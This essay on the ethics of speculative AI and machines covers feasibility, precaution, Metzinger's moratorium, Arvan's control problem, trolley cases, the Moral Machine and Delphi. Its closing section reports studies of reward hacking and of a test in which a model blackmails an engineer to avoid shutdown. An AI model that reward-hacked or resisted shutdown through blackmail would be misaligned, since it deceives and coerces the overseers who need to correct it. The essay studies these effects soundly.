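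Nordmann found a real case in a 2006 *Guardian* article that described a future of routine brain implants and memory enhancement. The article said this was "anything but" far-fetched, because it was the most conservative of a range of scenarios that people were fiercely debating. No brain scientists were consulted on the point, so the debate itself served as the evidence.

A manufacturer could do the same with the sentence about hospitals by printing only its second half in a brochure. Writers can't prevent every misuse, and they shouldn't give up a sound argument because someone may quote it badly. They can make misuse harder by saying in the same sentence whether the machine is feasible: "No existing robot can do this reliably, but if one could, hospitals ought to use it." Lazar's treatment of agents is a good model because it includes the future in which their development stalls, which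 makes it safer than his general claim that conditionals are harmless.

### Nordmann's futures, nearly twenty years later

Nordmann called the futures he criticised "incredible". Some of them have come much closer since 2007.

Brain implants that produce speech are the most striking example. In 2023 two research teams reported devices that turned a paralysed person's attempts to speak into text at about 60 and 80 words a minute. Using the conversion above, 60 words a minute is about 2,900 bits a minute. That is well short of the 7,200 needed for natural speech but more than 70 times the speed of 2006. The workshop's forecast for 2020 was too optimistic, but by much less than Nordmann's criticism suggested.

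Nordmann's argument about the nature of thought turned out to matter little. These devices record brain activity connected with moving the lips, tongue and jaw, so building them didn't require knowing where a thought is located or what gives it meaning. Nordmann had criticized journalists for accepting predictions about the brain without asking scientists, but he based much of his own doubt on philosophy of mind. An engineer might have told him that the speed depended on better electrodes and decoding software. Nordmann had also listed the privacy of thoughts among his foreshortened conditionals. In 2025 researchers decoded some sentences that people had only imagined saying, and tested ways to stop a device from picking up private inner speech.

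His view of the market has held up better. He doubted that healthy people would have any use for invasive implants when gloves, sensors and other external devices were improving so quickly. The people who receive speech implants are still patients who cannot speak clearly.

Machine agency has also come closer, in that programs now carry out long series of actions without anyone approving each step. But courts still look for a responsible person or company, and it's unclear what punishing a program would achieve. Nordmann also criticised Bostrom for arguing in 2006 that human-level AI was important to consider because nobody could rule it out within 50 years. The 50 years are not over, but few people would now call the possibility too remote to discuss.

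Other futures on his list look about as distant as they did then. Nobody has conquered ageing. Molecular manufacturing was supposed to bring global abundance within 20 to 50 years, but it has not appeared. Nanotechnology has instead produced new materials for textiles, cosmetics, electrical circuits and similar products.

We can't calculate a success rate from these examples, because Nordmann chose them to illustrate a mistake. A technology's later arrival also doesn't prove that it was credible in 2007, since he was asking what the evidence supported at the time, and a prediction can come true by luck. Confident doubts can be wrong, as can confident promises, and King and colleagues recall an example of each. Two biologists reported in 1984 that cloning mammals seemed impossible, but scientists cloned a sheep in 1996. The geneticist Francis Collins imagined in 1999 that patients would be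 getting drugs matched to their genes by 2010, but this took longer.

The comparison does show that "incredible" was too coarse a label. Nordmann applied it both to immortality, which had no working precursor, and to fast communication through implants, which had a slow precursor that patients were already using. He would have distinguished the two if he had asked the people building the devices his question about why we should accept a promise.

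His rule for recognising reasonable extrapolations was also to look for the scenarios that justify currently funded research. Under that rule, he could no longer dismiss superintelligence as a topic, because companies now raise money on the promise of building it. He would still want philosophers to examine that promise and its influence on present research before discussing life under superintelligence. Lazar's most cautious method also begins with that examination.

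The rule does not determine which questions will last. In 2007, a philosopher could have asked who should pay when a program causes harm that nobody instructed it to cause. That work would have been useful to lawyers then and would be even more useful now. A paper from the same year on the proper prison sentence for a robot would have contributed little to the law of 2026.

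## How to reach a verdict when feasibility is uncertain

A philosopher who has clearly described a machine and estimated whether anyone could build it still needs further premises to conclude that a government should ban it. Listing those premises shows how much of her argument depends on a guess about engineering.

### The premises of a verdict

Suppose someone argues that parliament should ban, this year, any care robot that overrides patients' refusals of treatment. The argument needs four claims. The first is a moral principle, such as "nobody should override a competent patient's refusal". The second, the application claim, is that the robot falls under this principle because it would override competent patients as well as confused ones. The third, the feasibility claim, is that someone could build the robot, say within ten years. The fourth, the timing claim, is that a ban passed this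 year would do enough good, compared with a later ban or none, to outweigh its drawbacks.

A conditional verdict requires fewer claims. Someone who says "If anyone builds such a robot, hospitals should not use it" doesn't have to defend the feasibility claim, because she only supposes that the robot is built. She doesn't need the timing claim either, because nobody has to do anything yet. She still needs the principle, because without it she would only be describing the robot. She also needs the application claim, because without it the principle might not apply to this robot.

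The call for a ban this year depends on all four premises. Its supporters need only claim some probability that the machine is feasible, but they can't drop the claim entirely, since banning an impossible machine protects nobody. The timing claim is the easiest to forget. Even if a robot is feasible and wicked, a new ban could be pointless because existing law on consent already covers it.

Some recommendations don't depend on whether a speculative machine is feasible. In *Emotional Alignment*, Schwitzgebel and Sebo (2025) argue that designers should make AI systems that prompt emotional reactions appropriate to the systems' real capacities and moral status. They say that AI systems with sentience and moral status might arrive soon or might never arrive, and that the policy applies either way. This is right, because even if no AI system ever becomes sentient, designers should still avoid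 making chatbots that seem to suffer. The argument's feasibility claim is about chatbots that people already use, so it is trivially true. A writer who can't tell whether a machine is coming can look for a policy that makes sense either way.

### Arguments from mere possibility

Many calls to act rely on the observation that something *could* happen. Hansson (2005), in *Great Uncertainty About Small Things*, calls these mere possibility arguments. In these arguments, A can lead to B, so people should not do A if B would be bad (the negative version) and should do A if B would be good (the positive version).

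Such arguments are sometimes sound. In Hansson's example, a visitor to an arms factory picks up a newly finished pistol, puts it to his head and is about to pull the trigger for fun when someone warns him that it might be loaded. There is no reason to think it is, but he should put it down anyway, since he gives up nothing of value by doing so. Hansson contrasts this with a proposal to stop research on tiny devices that carry drugs to the right organ, because they might turn out to be toxic after years of use. This argument is much less persuasive, since the devices might also cure diseases better than existing treatments do.

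The trouble is that anyone can invent as many of these arguments as they like, since almost any action could start a social conflict that ends in war. In *Neuroethics for Fantasyland or for the Clinic?* (2020), Hansson adds that the possibilities people discuss may be a biased selection, especially when only one side has money or passionate supporters.

Hansson proposes two tests. In the test of alternative effects, we look for an opposite effect of A that is at least as plausible and urgent as B. For example, brain implants might let someone control other people's behaviour, but they might also give disabled people back control of their own bodies. In the test of alternative causes, we ask whether something like B is just as plausible without A. Critics warned that nanotechnology would create a "nano divide" between those who had it and those who didn't. Hansson replies that any useful new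 technology can be expected to do the same, so the divide is no reason to single out nanotechnology.

An opposite effect that is equally plausible and urgent cancels the original argument but doesn't reverse it. Hansson's outline of the test ends by reversing the argument's conclusion, but he corrects this in a note. If a machine has a 1 per cent chance of doing 1,000 units of harm and a 1 per cent chance of doing 1,000 units of good, these two possibilities give us no reason to build it or to ban it. They would favour building it only if the good were more likely or more important than the harm.

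The tests work well on moral machines. A machine that argues brilliantly about ethics could persuade people to commit atrocities, but it could also dissuade them. The mere possibility of the first outcome is no reason for a ban until someone explains why it is more credible than the second. The worry that such machines would widen the gap between rich and poor hospitals applies equally to expensive scanners, so it is not specific to moral machines.

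However, Hansson also lets two effects cancel when nobody can tell which is more plausible. Being unable to rank their chances doesn't make them equal, and one effect may be a hundred times as likely as the other. Research can therefore overturn the result. Sometimes research removes a possibility from the discussion. In 1969 some people feared that "polywater", a supposed new form of water, would convert all the natural water on Earth and end life. Its alleged properties made little chemical sense, and scientists soon showed that it did not exist.

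Hansson mentions some signs that the possibilities that survive are serious, including novelty, effects with no limit in space or time, and interference with complex systems that are in balance. A superintelligence that copies itself around the world would show at least the first two, while a rude care robot would show none.

### One decision in numbers

If a writer can at least give a range for the chance that a machine will arrive, a simple calculation shows whether the range matters. Let *p* be the chance that someone builds the machine, *L* the harm it would do if nobody acted beforehand, *e* the share of that harm that acting now would avert, and *c* the cost of acting. If we can measure all the harms and costs in the same units, we should act now when

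*p* × *e* × *L* > *c*

Suppose a ban would avert half the harm, so *e* = 0.5, and that *L* = 1,000 and *c* = 10. The ban is worth its cost if *p* is greater than 10 ÷ 500, or 0.02. If experts' estimates of *p* run from 0.001 to 0.2, the ban averts an expected harm of 0.5 on the lowest estimate and 100 on the highest, against a cost of 10 in both cases. Two people who agree on every moral question can therefore reach opposite verdicts because they disagree about engineering.

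The case is not evenly balanced. If we give the highest estimate a one-in-ten chance of being right and the lowest a nine-in-ten chance, the weighted average is 0.0209, just above the threshold. A few alarmed experts can therefore decide the verdict, so a writer should explain how much weight their estimates get and why.

The other quantities matter as much as *p*. If most laboratories would ignore the ban, *e* might be only 0.05, and the threshold rises to 0.2. If the harm is 1,000,000 instead of 1,000, the original threshold falls to 0.00002, or one chance in 50,000. Nobody can estimate the chance of an unprecedented machine that precisely. The calculation is then a mere possibility argument expressed in numbers, and we should look for equally large benefits that the ban might prevent.

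A government could also wait for evidence. Suppose a study costing 2 would establish whether someone is going to build the machine, and a ban imposed after the study would avert 40 per cent of the harm instead of 50. The government would then pay for the ban only if someone is going to build the machine, so the expected benefit of studying first is *p* × (400 − 10) − 2, compared with zero for doing nothing.

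| Chance that someone builds the machine | Net benefit of a ban now | Net benefit of studying first | Best choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | −9.5 | −1.6 | Do nothing |
| 0.01 | −5 | 1.9 | Study first |
| 0.02 | 0 | 5.8 | Study first |
| 0.05 | 15 | 17.5 | Study first |
| 0.2 | 90 | 76 | Ban now |

With these figures, studying first is best for any chance between about 0.5 and 7.3 per cent. At 5 per cent, an immediate ban easily passes the original test but is still not the best choice. If delay meant that the later ban averted only 30 per cent of the harm, however, studying first would be worth 12.5 at a 5 per cent chance, and the immediate ban would be better. Real studies also rarely settle such a question completely, so waiting is less valuable than it looks in the table.

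A decision about whether to take a precaution should account for the risk that it will stay in place after it is no longer needed. Hansson's example is the lifelong ban on blood donation by men who have sex with men, which countries introduced in the early 1980s to keep HIV out of the blood supply. Better blood tests later made a short waiting period sufficient, but in 2020 many countries still had the lifelong ban. A more encouraging case is research on recombinant DNA, which scientists make by joining DNA from different sources. Researchers voluntarily put off some experiments in July 1974, agreed on safeguards at a conference in February 1975, and resumed work. Even so, Hansson complains that much of the ethical literature on biotechnology still repeats the fears of that time.

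### Are duties sums?

A Kantian could object to the whole calculation on the grounds that some acts are wrong however much good they do. Pruss (2026) offers an argument of this kind against making AI persons. He argues that people make artifacts to serve their own purposes, so making a person as an artifact treats that person as a mere means. He thinks this holds even if the makers only want the AI to live its own free life, since that would still be their purpose for it. Parents also have purposes in having children, so Pruss needs a relevant difference between making a person and having a child. He also says that the designers of a digital person would decide its basic purposes in life, which may be such a difference.

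If Pruss is right, we can know that making an AI person is wrong without estimating *L* or *p*. *p* is unnecessary because an act can be wrong even if no one will ever be able to perform it. But both estimates matter in deciding whether parliament should spend this year on a ban, because legislators have limited time and other duties.

Probability also matters to the builders. Suppose a company thinks there is a 1 per cent chance that its next system will be a person. If the duty forbids taking any chance, it may forbid much ordinary software, since few philosophers are certain about consciousness. If it forbids only a serious chance, someone has to set a threshold for what counts as serious, though that threshold need not come from adding up harms.

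Hansson's *Hypothetical Retrospection* (2007) proposes a way to judge a decision without adding everything up. We imagine that one possible future has come about and look back from it at the decision, judging it by our present values and by what people knew when they made it. For instance, we could imagine a 2050 in which a ban held and conscious machines turned out to be impossible, and another in which there was no ban and millions of machines suffer. A ban that sacrificed little might be defensible from both viewpoints. A ban that had also stopped the development of implants for paralysed patients would be much harder to defend if conscious machines turned out to be impossible. The method is less helpful when every option looks indefensible in some future.

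### Metzinger's moratorium

In *Artificial Suffering*, Metzinger (2021) argues in full for the moratorium he had mentioned alongside his anti-natalist scenario. He wants a global ban until 2050 on all research that directly aims at artificial consciousness or knowingly risks creating it. He fears an "explosion" of suffering in machines, like the one that began when animals evolved complex nervous systems.

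He relies on two moral principles. One is that nobody should risk increasing total suffering without very good reasons, especially if the increase could be dramatic and irreversible. The other is that preventing suffering matters more than increasing happiness.

Metzinger's application claim is that some conscious machines might suffer. He lists four necessary conditions for suffering. The machine must be conscious. It must have a conscious model of itself, so it can experience states as its own. It must be able to have negative states, which it wants to end. These states must also be "transparent", meaning that the machine experiences them as simply real and can't recognize them as products of its own processing. Engineers could prevent suffering by reliably blocking any one of these conditions. Metzinger doesn't claim that meeting all four is enough for suffering, but because it might be,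 he thinks we should give moral consideration to any system that meets them.

The ban covers more than Metzinger's argument supports, given his own conditions for suffering. *On the ethics of constructing conscious AI* (2023), which discusses the moratorium, stresses that sentience does not have to include a self. A machine that was conscious but had no model of itself could not suffer on his account, yet the ban would make research aimed at building it illegal. He could defend the wider ban as a precaution, since nobody knows how to make a machine conscious and be sure that it has no self.

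*Should we fear* (2018) argued for a moratorium and described the problem as "probably still quite distant". In 2021 Metzinger makes a weaker claim about feasibility, saying only that we do not know that artificial consciousness will inevitably emerge and do not know that it never will. There might be no self-conscious machines for centuries, or they might come to outnumber human beings.

Metzinger calls the risk "incalculable" and says that it is unethical to run incalculable risks of this magnitude. But if nobody can calculate the chance, we can't show that it exceeds a threshold, so his argument depends on how bad the outcome could be, which makes it a mere possibility argument. When we apply the test of alternative effects, we find that enormous numbers of conscious machines might also be happy. The two possibilities cancel out for someone who gives joy and suffering equal weight and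 can't tell which is more likely, but not for Metzinger, because he gives priority to suffering. His case for the moratorium therefore depends heavily on that priority, which he states in one sentence and supports mainly by referring readers to another author.

He could reply that the evidence isn't balanced, since the only process known to have produced consciousness also produced a vast amount of suffering. But he also says that rational machines might be free of the craving for existence, which he considers one of the deepest causes of human suffering. What happened to animals may then be a poor guide to what would happen to machines.

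The timing claim has problems too. Metzinger argues the matter is urgent because technology is developing quickly and companies might profit from artificial suffering if it made their systems learn faster. But a company that is sure its systems can't be conscious is not *knowingly* risking anything, so the ban might not cover it. Metzinger also admits that the research needed to understand suffering could lead to the first artificial suffering. Either problem would lower the share of harm the ban averts. His answer to the worry about precautions that never end is better, because he asks for research alongside the ban and expects the results to show whether to repeal it early, refine it or extend it beyond 2050.

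Krzanowski (2024), in *Questioning the Moratorium on Synthetic Phenomenology*, rejects Metzinger's argument as a category error, like saying that the number two is blue. He thinks Metzinger moves without justification from living creatures, which we know suffer, to imaginary machines, and then to real ones. He does not object to such speculation in philosophy, but denies that it can support a call for action.

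Metzinger's argument doesn't seem to be a category error. An engineer who warns that a planned bridge could collapse also reasons from existing bridges to an imaginary one and then to a future one, and her reasoning is good if the planned bridge resembles the existing ones in the right ways. Metzinger lacks evidence that the machines he imagines resemble existing systems in the right ways. Krzanowski also says Metzinger holds that every conscious system suffers, but Metzinger says we can easily conceive of self-conscious beings who don't.

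A careful version of the conclusion would be that governments should ban some research until scientists understand the risk better, provided that three conditions hold: the research has a realistic chance of creating machines that suffer, preventing suffering matters more than creating happiness, and a ban would prevent more suffering than it prolonged. To demand the ban now, Metzinger has to assert all three, and he has given the least support to the first.

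### Arvan's trilemma

Arvan (2022) argues in *Varieties of Artificial Moral Agency and the New Control Problem* that engineers could build three types of artificial moral agent, each of which would create its own control problem. The table sorts his main points.

| Line of the argument | Label |
|---|---|
| An inhuman agent learns or follows moral rules without understanding them as people do | Description |
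| A better-human agent understands morality somewhat as people do, but without some of their faults | Description |
| A human-like agent has a moral psychology like ours | Description |
| Artificial general intelligence, with abilities like ours or greater, may arrive in the foreseeable future | Feasibility claim |
| Inhuman agents would probably behave inhumanely | Prediction |
| Better-human agents might lose some human faults and magnify others | Prediction |
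| Human-like agents would plausibly be persons with rights like ours | Application claim |
| Neither people nor such agents may dominate the other | Moral principle |
| Nobody yet knows how to solve these problems | Claim about present knowledge |
| Ethicists and developers must study the problems more carefully | Verdict |

The AI researcher Stuart Russell proposes a machine whose only aim is to satisfy people's preferences about their future lives. It would learn these preferences from their behaviour, but Russell would have it ignore any preference that others suffer. Arvan asks how the machine would recognise such preferences. If its makers defined them as preferences for anything that causes severe distress, it might free every prisoner and stop parents from sending misbehaving children to their rooms. To do better, it would have to distinguish justified distress from unjustified distress,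 which requires moral understanding more like ours.

Removing human faults brings a different danger, because a machine without selfishness or weakness of will might become a zealot, willing to sacrifice millions of people for the greater good. Arvan adds that people disagree about what a better human being would be like, so some would admire a machine that others considered monstrous.

A human-like agent would have our faults and might have much greater powers. It might dominate people if they left it free, and controlling it with a kill switch might mean dominating a person. Arvan takes from Hume and John Rawls the idea that justice is realistic only among beings with roughly similar powers, and he doubts that people and such machines would meet this condition. Limiting the machines' intelligence might be unjust, and enhancing humans to keep up might start an arms race.

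Some of Arvan's predictions need more evidence than he gives. He cites a study in which students imagined that their present lives were a virtual reality and that in real life they were inmates of a maximum-security prison. Only 13 per cent wanted to return to real life. Arvan asks what would stop Russell's machine from concluding that most people would prefer a virtual heaven to the actual world. But not wanting to wake up in prison is different from wanting to leave one's actual life, so the study gives little reason to expect this outcome.

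The feasibility claim is also about general intelligence rather than any of the three types. Arvan says it is plausible that *only* a general intelligence would have consciousness and free will. Even if so, a general intelligence might have neither, so its arrival would not show that human-like agents were possible. He also says nobody has an adequate account of human moral psychology, which engineers might need to build the better-human and human-like types. Aijaz's *Contesting Artificial Moral Agents* sets aside Moor's full ethical agents because their existence is "not imminent". Arvan and Aijaz need not disagree, since a machine can be foreseeable without being imminent, but the difference matters to anyone deciding what to regulate this year.

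Arvan's verdict is much milder than his examples, several of which come from films about machines that enslave or exterminate humanity. He says the problems "may or may not be surmountable" and asks for more research. Anyone who cites him in favour of a ban must also argue that a ban would work, and that either the problems are insoluble or the danger is too great to wait for solutions. His conclusion could be restated as the claim that if engineers build a general intelligence of any of these three types, they will face a control problem that nobody can yet solve, though he has not shown that they can build each type or that the problems have no solution. This conclusion does not apply to a medicine-reminder robot, which is not a general intelligence.

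### Should an AI person be safe?

Schwitzgebel's (2025) argument about servile machines in *Against Designing “Safe” and “Aligned” AI Persons (Even If They’re Happy)* opens with the example of Klara, the narrator of Kazuo Ishiguro's novel *Klara and the Sun*. Klara is an artificial friend designed to be utterly devoted to a disabled girl, and she would gladly give her life to make the girl's even slightly better. At the end of the novel, she stands in a junkyard, contentedly remembering her years of service.

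Schwitzgebel calls an AI system safe if people can rely on it not to act against human interests, and aligned if its goals match human goals. He uses "person" for anything with moral standing similar to a human's, perhaps because it can feel joy, suffer, reason and flourish. He argues that, in general, nobody should design persons to be safe and aligned. Persons with proper self-respect will sometimes harm others when their own interests justify it, and they won't reliably adopt other people's goals when these conflict with their interests. A designer who guarantees safety and alignment therefore has to leave out self-respect.

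The moral principle is that persons should have appropriate self-respect. The application claim is largely conceptual, because it follows from what "safe", "aligned" and "self-respect" mean. Schwitzgebel doesn't need a feasibility claim, because his conclusion applies to any AI persons there may be. He also doesn't need to claim that Klara is unhappy. A calculation that counted only her feelings and the girl's might recommend making more Klaras.

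A critic could say that devotion is compatible with self-respect, since some nurses and parents give up almost everything for others and we admire them for it. Schwitzgebel could answer that a nurse is able to refuse, whereas Klara's makers designed her so that she never would. The critic has a better point about safety. Decent people can be relied on not to harm us in nearly all circumstances, and that reliability doesn't make them servile. Schwitzgebel's argument is strongest against designing a person who would let herself be destroyed for someone's convenience, and weaker against designing one who reliably keeps the moral rules we expect everyone to keep.

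It also doesn't follow that anyone should make unsafe AI persons. If safe ones would be servile, perhaps people should not make AI persons at all, at least for now. Pruss would forbid making any AI persons, even those with perfect self-respect.

Schwitzgebel's conclusion would be harder to misapply in this form: "If a company ever creates an AI system with the moral standing of a human being, it should not design that system to put human interests before its own in every conflict. This does not justify removing safeguards from a system without that standing." An engineer could accept both sentences and still not know what to do with a system that might have that standing. She would need another principle about how to treat beings whose moral standing is in doubt.

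## When a description is taken for a recommendation

Careful wording can make a verdict harder to misapply, but people also find advice in work that contains no verdict. Engineers have treated the trolley problem as a test for self-driving cars, and the makers of an AI system that predicted people's moral opinions had to warn visitors about its answers. More recently, researchers have asked whether a language model trained on descriptions of dangerous machines starts to behave like those machines.

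### What the trolley problem was for

Philippa Foot introduced the trolley problem in 1967. A runaway trolley will kill five people unless someone diverts it onto another track, where it will kill one. Most people think diverting it is permissible. In a later version, the only way to save the five is to push someone onto the track, and this seems wrong, although one person dies and five live in both cases. Foot explained such contrasts by arguing that duties not to harm people usually outweigh duties to help them.

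Philippa Foot introduced the trolley case in order to discuss abortion. In *Moral Dilemmas for Moral Machines*, LaCroix (2022) explains that trolleys suited her purpose because people have fewer settled opinions about them than about abortion. He thinks such a thought experiment supports only the conditional conclusion that if your intuitions are roughly these, a particular principle explains why. It doesn't establish what anyone should do with a real trolley.

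At least one writer applied the trolley case to self-driving cars to make engineers more modest, though others wanted an answer to it. In Robohub's *Slow down that runaway ethical trolley* (2015), he recalls using a version of the case in 2012 to argue that designers don't always have a single right choice, and that engineers shouldn't presume to know one.

Suppose a car is about to hit five pedestrians and could instead swerve into a barrier, killing its passenger. To face this choice, the car must recognise the pedestrians as people, calculate that braking won't save them, predict who will die on each course, and still have enough control to take either one. Foot could harmlessly stipulate such details in her story, but in a paper about traffic they are claims about engineering. In *Never Mind the Trolley*, Himmelreich (2018) argues that technical limitations put these assumptions in tension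 with one another. A car that could detect and predict this much would usually have detected the pedestrians in time to stop.

Real cars have failed at a much earlier stage. In 2018 a self-driving vehicle in Tempe, Arizona, killed Elaine Herzberg, who was walking her bicycle in the street. According to LaCroix, the system apparently kept reclassifying her as a vehicle, a person or some other object, and its software did not account for jaywalkers. A ranking of lawful pedestrians above jaywalkers would not have helped a car that couldn't recognise a jaywalker. Himmelreich would rather have philosophers study ordinary situations, such as approaching a crossing with limited visibility.

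### Forty million decisions

In the Moral Machine, an online game that MIT researchers launched in 2016, players chose between two outcomes for each unavoidable crash. The choices set people against pets, passengers against pedestrians, larger groups against smaller ones, men against women, the young against the old, the fit against the less fit, people of high status against people of low status, lawful pedestrians against jaywalkers, and staying on course against swerving.

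*The Moral Machine experiment* (Awad, Dsouza and colleagues, 2018) reported 40 million decisions in ten languages from 233 countries and territories, though MIT News noted that only 130 of those places supplied 100 or more responses. Players tended to save people over animals, larger groups over smaller ones, and the young over the old. The researchers also found three large clusters of countries with different preferences, which correlated with their institutions and cultures.

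This is useful evidence about what the players preferred, but they weren't a random sample of humanity, since people with easy internet access are overrepresented. The two-way choice also gave players no way to say that a car should never take age into account. A player who believed this could only make choices that averaged out over many accidents, which would look like indifference to age rather than a principle.

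LaCroix reports that, according to Awad, the original purpose of the Moral Machine experiment was purely descriptive. But Awad and two of his co-authors worked with Noothigattu and others on a 2018 proposal for a "voting-based system for ethical decision making", which would use the players' choices to automate decisions. LaCroix objects that this infers what a car ought to do from what people prefer. A more practical objection is that voters know they are helping to make a rule for everyone, whereas these players were answering a survey in the form of a game.

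Readers who took the results as a step toward rules for cars are not entirely to blame, because the paper's wording encouraged that reading. In the abstract of the published article, Awad and colleagues express the hope that the preferences will contribute to "global, socially acceptable principles for machine ethics". Their accepted manuscript even had the subtitle "40 Million Decisions and the Path to Universal Machine Ethics".

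### The German rules

The Ethics Commission on Automated and Connected Driving (2017), whose job was to recommend rules, came to a different answer about age. The German transport minister appointed the commission, whose fourteen members included philosophers, lawyers, theologians and engineers. They deliberated for ten months. In iMOVE Australia's summary of their rules, protecting human life always comes first, so a car should damage property before it injures a person. If an accident is unavoidable, the rules forbid any distinction between people by age, gender, or physical or mental constitution. TUM's *World's first ethical guidelines for automated driving*, an interview with commission member Christoph Lütge, is headlined "Programmers should not decide who lives and who dies".

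The commission forbade a distinction that players of the Moral Machine were willing to make, but neither refutes the other. The players' choices might help a government guess how the public will react to the rule, but they don't show that the rule is wrong. The commission had to state a principle and take responsibility for it, which the players didn't have to do.

### Dilemmas as tests

LaCroix mainly criticizes using dilemmas as benchmarks. A benchmark is a set of test problems and a way of scoring the answers. An image classifier's score of 85 per cent is meaningful because each test picture has a correct label. But when researchers test a car's decisions against the Moral Machine data, the "correct" answer is whatever the players preferred on average.

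Suppose 55 per cent of players would save a surgeon rather than a cleaner. A car that always sacrificed the cleaner would agree with the majority every time and score 100 per cent. The score measures only agreement with the players, so it would be the same even if their preference were pure snobbery. LaCroix calls it a category mistake to measure ethics with such scores. He also worries that companies, where most AI research now takes place, could advertise a car as ethical because it had passed such a test. *Metaethical Perspectives on 'Benchmarking' AI Ethics* (2022) adds that a customer might prefer a car that always put its passenger first.

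Someone who thinks there are no moral facts could reply that agreement with people is the best measure available. LaCroix accepts this, but says that researchers often believe they are measuring ethics when they are measuring opinion. That seems right, but he goes too far in saying that moral dilemmas have no right answer by design. Running over a child to spare a cat would be a mistake on almost any moral theory, and the Moral Machine included choices between people and pets. Engineers could reasonably reject a car for failing such easy cases, but passing them would not be enough to certify it, because the car could still be bad at the hard ones.

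Defenders of trolley cases mostly defend their use in working out moral principles. Keeling (2019), in *Why Trolley Problems Matter for the Ethics of Automated Vehicles*, rejects four arguments for dismissing the cases. One, the "Not Going to Happen Argument", is that such cases won't occur in practice. The others are that there is a moral difference between trolleys and cars, that deliberation is impossible, and that trolley cases pose the wrong question. Keeling also gives an account of how the cases can inform the ethics of automated vehicles. An unlikely case can be informative because it can isolate a principle that also applies to common situations. For example, if it is wrong to shift danger onto a bystander in a certain crash, it may also be wrong for a car to give a lorry more room by driving closer to a cyclist, which drivers do every day.

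*The Ethics of Automated Vehicles* (Lawlor, 2022) shows how much further argument is needed to get from a thought experiment to a recommendation. Lawlor assumes that we should divert the trolley in the standard case. An engineer who copied that answer would build a car that swerves. But Lawlor concludes that, because of the way moral and legal responsibilities are distributed on the road, a car should not swerve to avoid someone in its path unless it can do so without imposing risks on others.

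LaCroix and Keeling can therefore both be right. LaCroix allows that dilemmas have proper uses in machine ethics, and a philosopher who argues from a dilemma to a principle, and then from the principle to a rule for cars, isn't using the dilemma to look up the correct answer. Pacific Standard's *Is the Trolley Problem Derailing the Ethics of Self-Driving Cars?* reports a more modest use by Pamela Robinson, a philosopher who works on ethical algorithms for cars. She finds the trolley problem useful with people who doubt that ethics matters for cars at all.

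### Delphi's opinions

Delphi's description of people's moral judgements took the form of verdicts. The Allen Institute for AI put the system online in October 2021, and anyone could type in an action and get a short moral judgement. *Can Machines Learn Morality?* (2021), the preprint that introduced it, describes the training data as 1.7 million "descriptive judgments on everyday situations". Crowdworkers, who are paid to do small online tasks, had supplied these judgements for existing datasets.

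*A Word on Machine Ethics* (2021), a reply to the preprint, quotes the researchers' claim that Delphi is "the first unified model of descriptive ethics" and their denial that it is a normative system. It argues that even a diverse and representative collection of judgements would be useful only for descriptive ethics, while a model that generates new judgements "cannot avoid creating and reinforcing norms". A system that gives one answer to each question has to take a side where people disagree, whereas a descriptive study can record the disagreement. The reply also points out that the last of the researchers' four stages for a machine ethics system is "Judge".

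The criticism applies most strongly to the form of Delphi's answers. In Carnegie Council's *Money Can't Buy You Morality*, Delphi labels spending $15 billion on Christmas presents for one's own children "wasteful", but $15 million okay. Few of the crowdworkers can have considered either sum, so these answers are extrapolated from their other judgements. Researchers could check a prediction such as "About 80 per cent of our crowdworkers would probably call this wasteful", but "It's wasteful" is a verdict, which the replacement test for hidden verdicts would catch. A model that reported percentages might still influence people who like to agree with the majority, but its answers would no longer be moral verdicts. The claim that such a model *cannot* avoid being normative is therefore a little too strong.

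The researchers themselves assessed Delphi in ways that suit a moral adviser but make little sense for a survey. According to Discover's *Ethical AI Matches Human Judgements in 90 per cent of Moral Dilemmas*, they complained that Delphi had trouble with unlawful acts, since "being in a hurry" should never make it acceptable to run a red light. If the aim is to predict what people think, all that matters is whether people accept hurry as an excuse. They also tested Delphi against the Universal Declaration of Human Rights, which is a standard for how people ought to be treated, not a record of popular opinion.

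Carnegie Council reports that the Institute initially billed Delphi as a "moral machine". Visitors soon got it to make racist, sexist and pro-genocidal pronouncements. The website added a disclaimer within days, and shortly afterwards it made users tick three boxes before asking anything. Nautilus' *AI Is Already Making Moral Choices for Us* nevertheless introduced Delphi just after suggesting that an AI might serve as a moral guide if people trusted it enough. In the journal version, *Investigating machine moral judgement through the Delphi experiment*, Jiang, Hwang and colleagues (2025) observe that millions of people already use chatbots' outputs as decision aids. That is a good reason to study machine moral judgement, and also a reason to expect that people will treat any judgement a machine gives them as advice.

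### When machines read about machines

In pretraining, the first stage of training, language models learn to predict text that includes novels, news and philosophy about AI. If these documents often describe AI systems that deceive people to avoid being switched off, a model might learn to predict this behaviour from any AI character, including the assistant it is later trained to play. In *Self-fulfilling misalignment data might be poisoning our AI models*, the DeepMind researcher Alexander Turner, writing as TurnTrout (2025), proposed ways to test for this effect and prevent it. "Misalignment" means behaviour that goes against what developers intended. Turner told the publication Transformer that self-fulfilling misalignment was still "pretty hypothetical".

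A model can repeat a behaviour just because it has learned that stories about machines continue that way. An essay that condemns deceptive machines might therefore teach deception as effectively as a story that admires them, although experiments so far haven't shown whether condemnation makes a difference.

*Training on Documents About Reward Hacking Induces Reward Hacking* (Hu, Wright and colleagues, 2025) reports an early test. Reward hacking means getting a high score for a task while defeating its purpose. The researchers, at the AI company Anthropic, generated one set of documents in which the company's model Claude often does this and another in which Claude never does. The documents discussed reward hacking but contained no demonstrations of it. The researchers then trained several models further on one set or the other.

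*Alignment Pretraining* (2026), a study by Geodesic Research, tested the idea during pretraining. The researchers trained models with 6.9 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a network) on varying amounts of text about badly or well behaved AI. They then gave the models thousands of short scenarios with two possible actions and counted how often the models chose the misaligned one.

*Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) starts from a fictional test in which Claude could avoid being shut down by blackmailing an engineer. The Anthropic team gave a model documents about the principles Claude should follow, along with stories about admirable AI systems, and measured how often it still chose blackmail.

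| Experiment | What the researchers counted | Without added text | Text about badly behaved AI | Text about well behaved AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hu and colleagues, largest model | Reward hacking | 4.7% | 9.1% | 3.5% |
| Hu and colleagues, Haiku model | Reward hacking | 4.1% | 7.2% | 2.9% |
| *Alignment Pretraining*, before further training | Misaligned choices | 45% | 51% | 9% |
| Kutasov and colleagues | Blackmail | 65% | Not tested | 19% |

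The evidence that bad descriptions do harm is weaker than the headlines suggest. Hu and colleagues nearly doubled the rate of reward hacking in their two most capable models but found no increase in one of the others. Realistic post-training, the later stage that turns a text predictor into an assistant, then removed nearly all of the increase in the most harmful behaviours and left much smaller effects on the milder ones. They ask readers to treat the work as preliminary.

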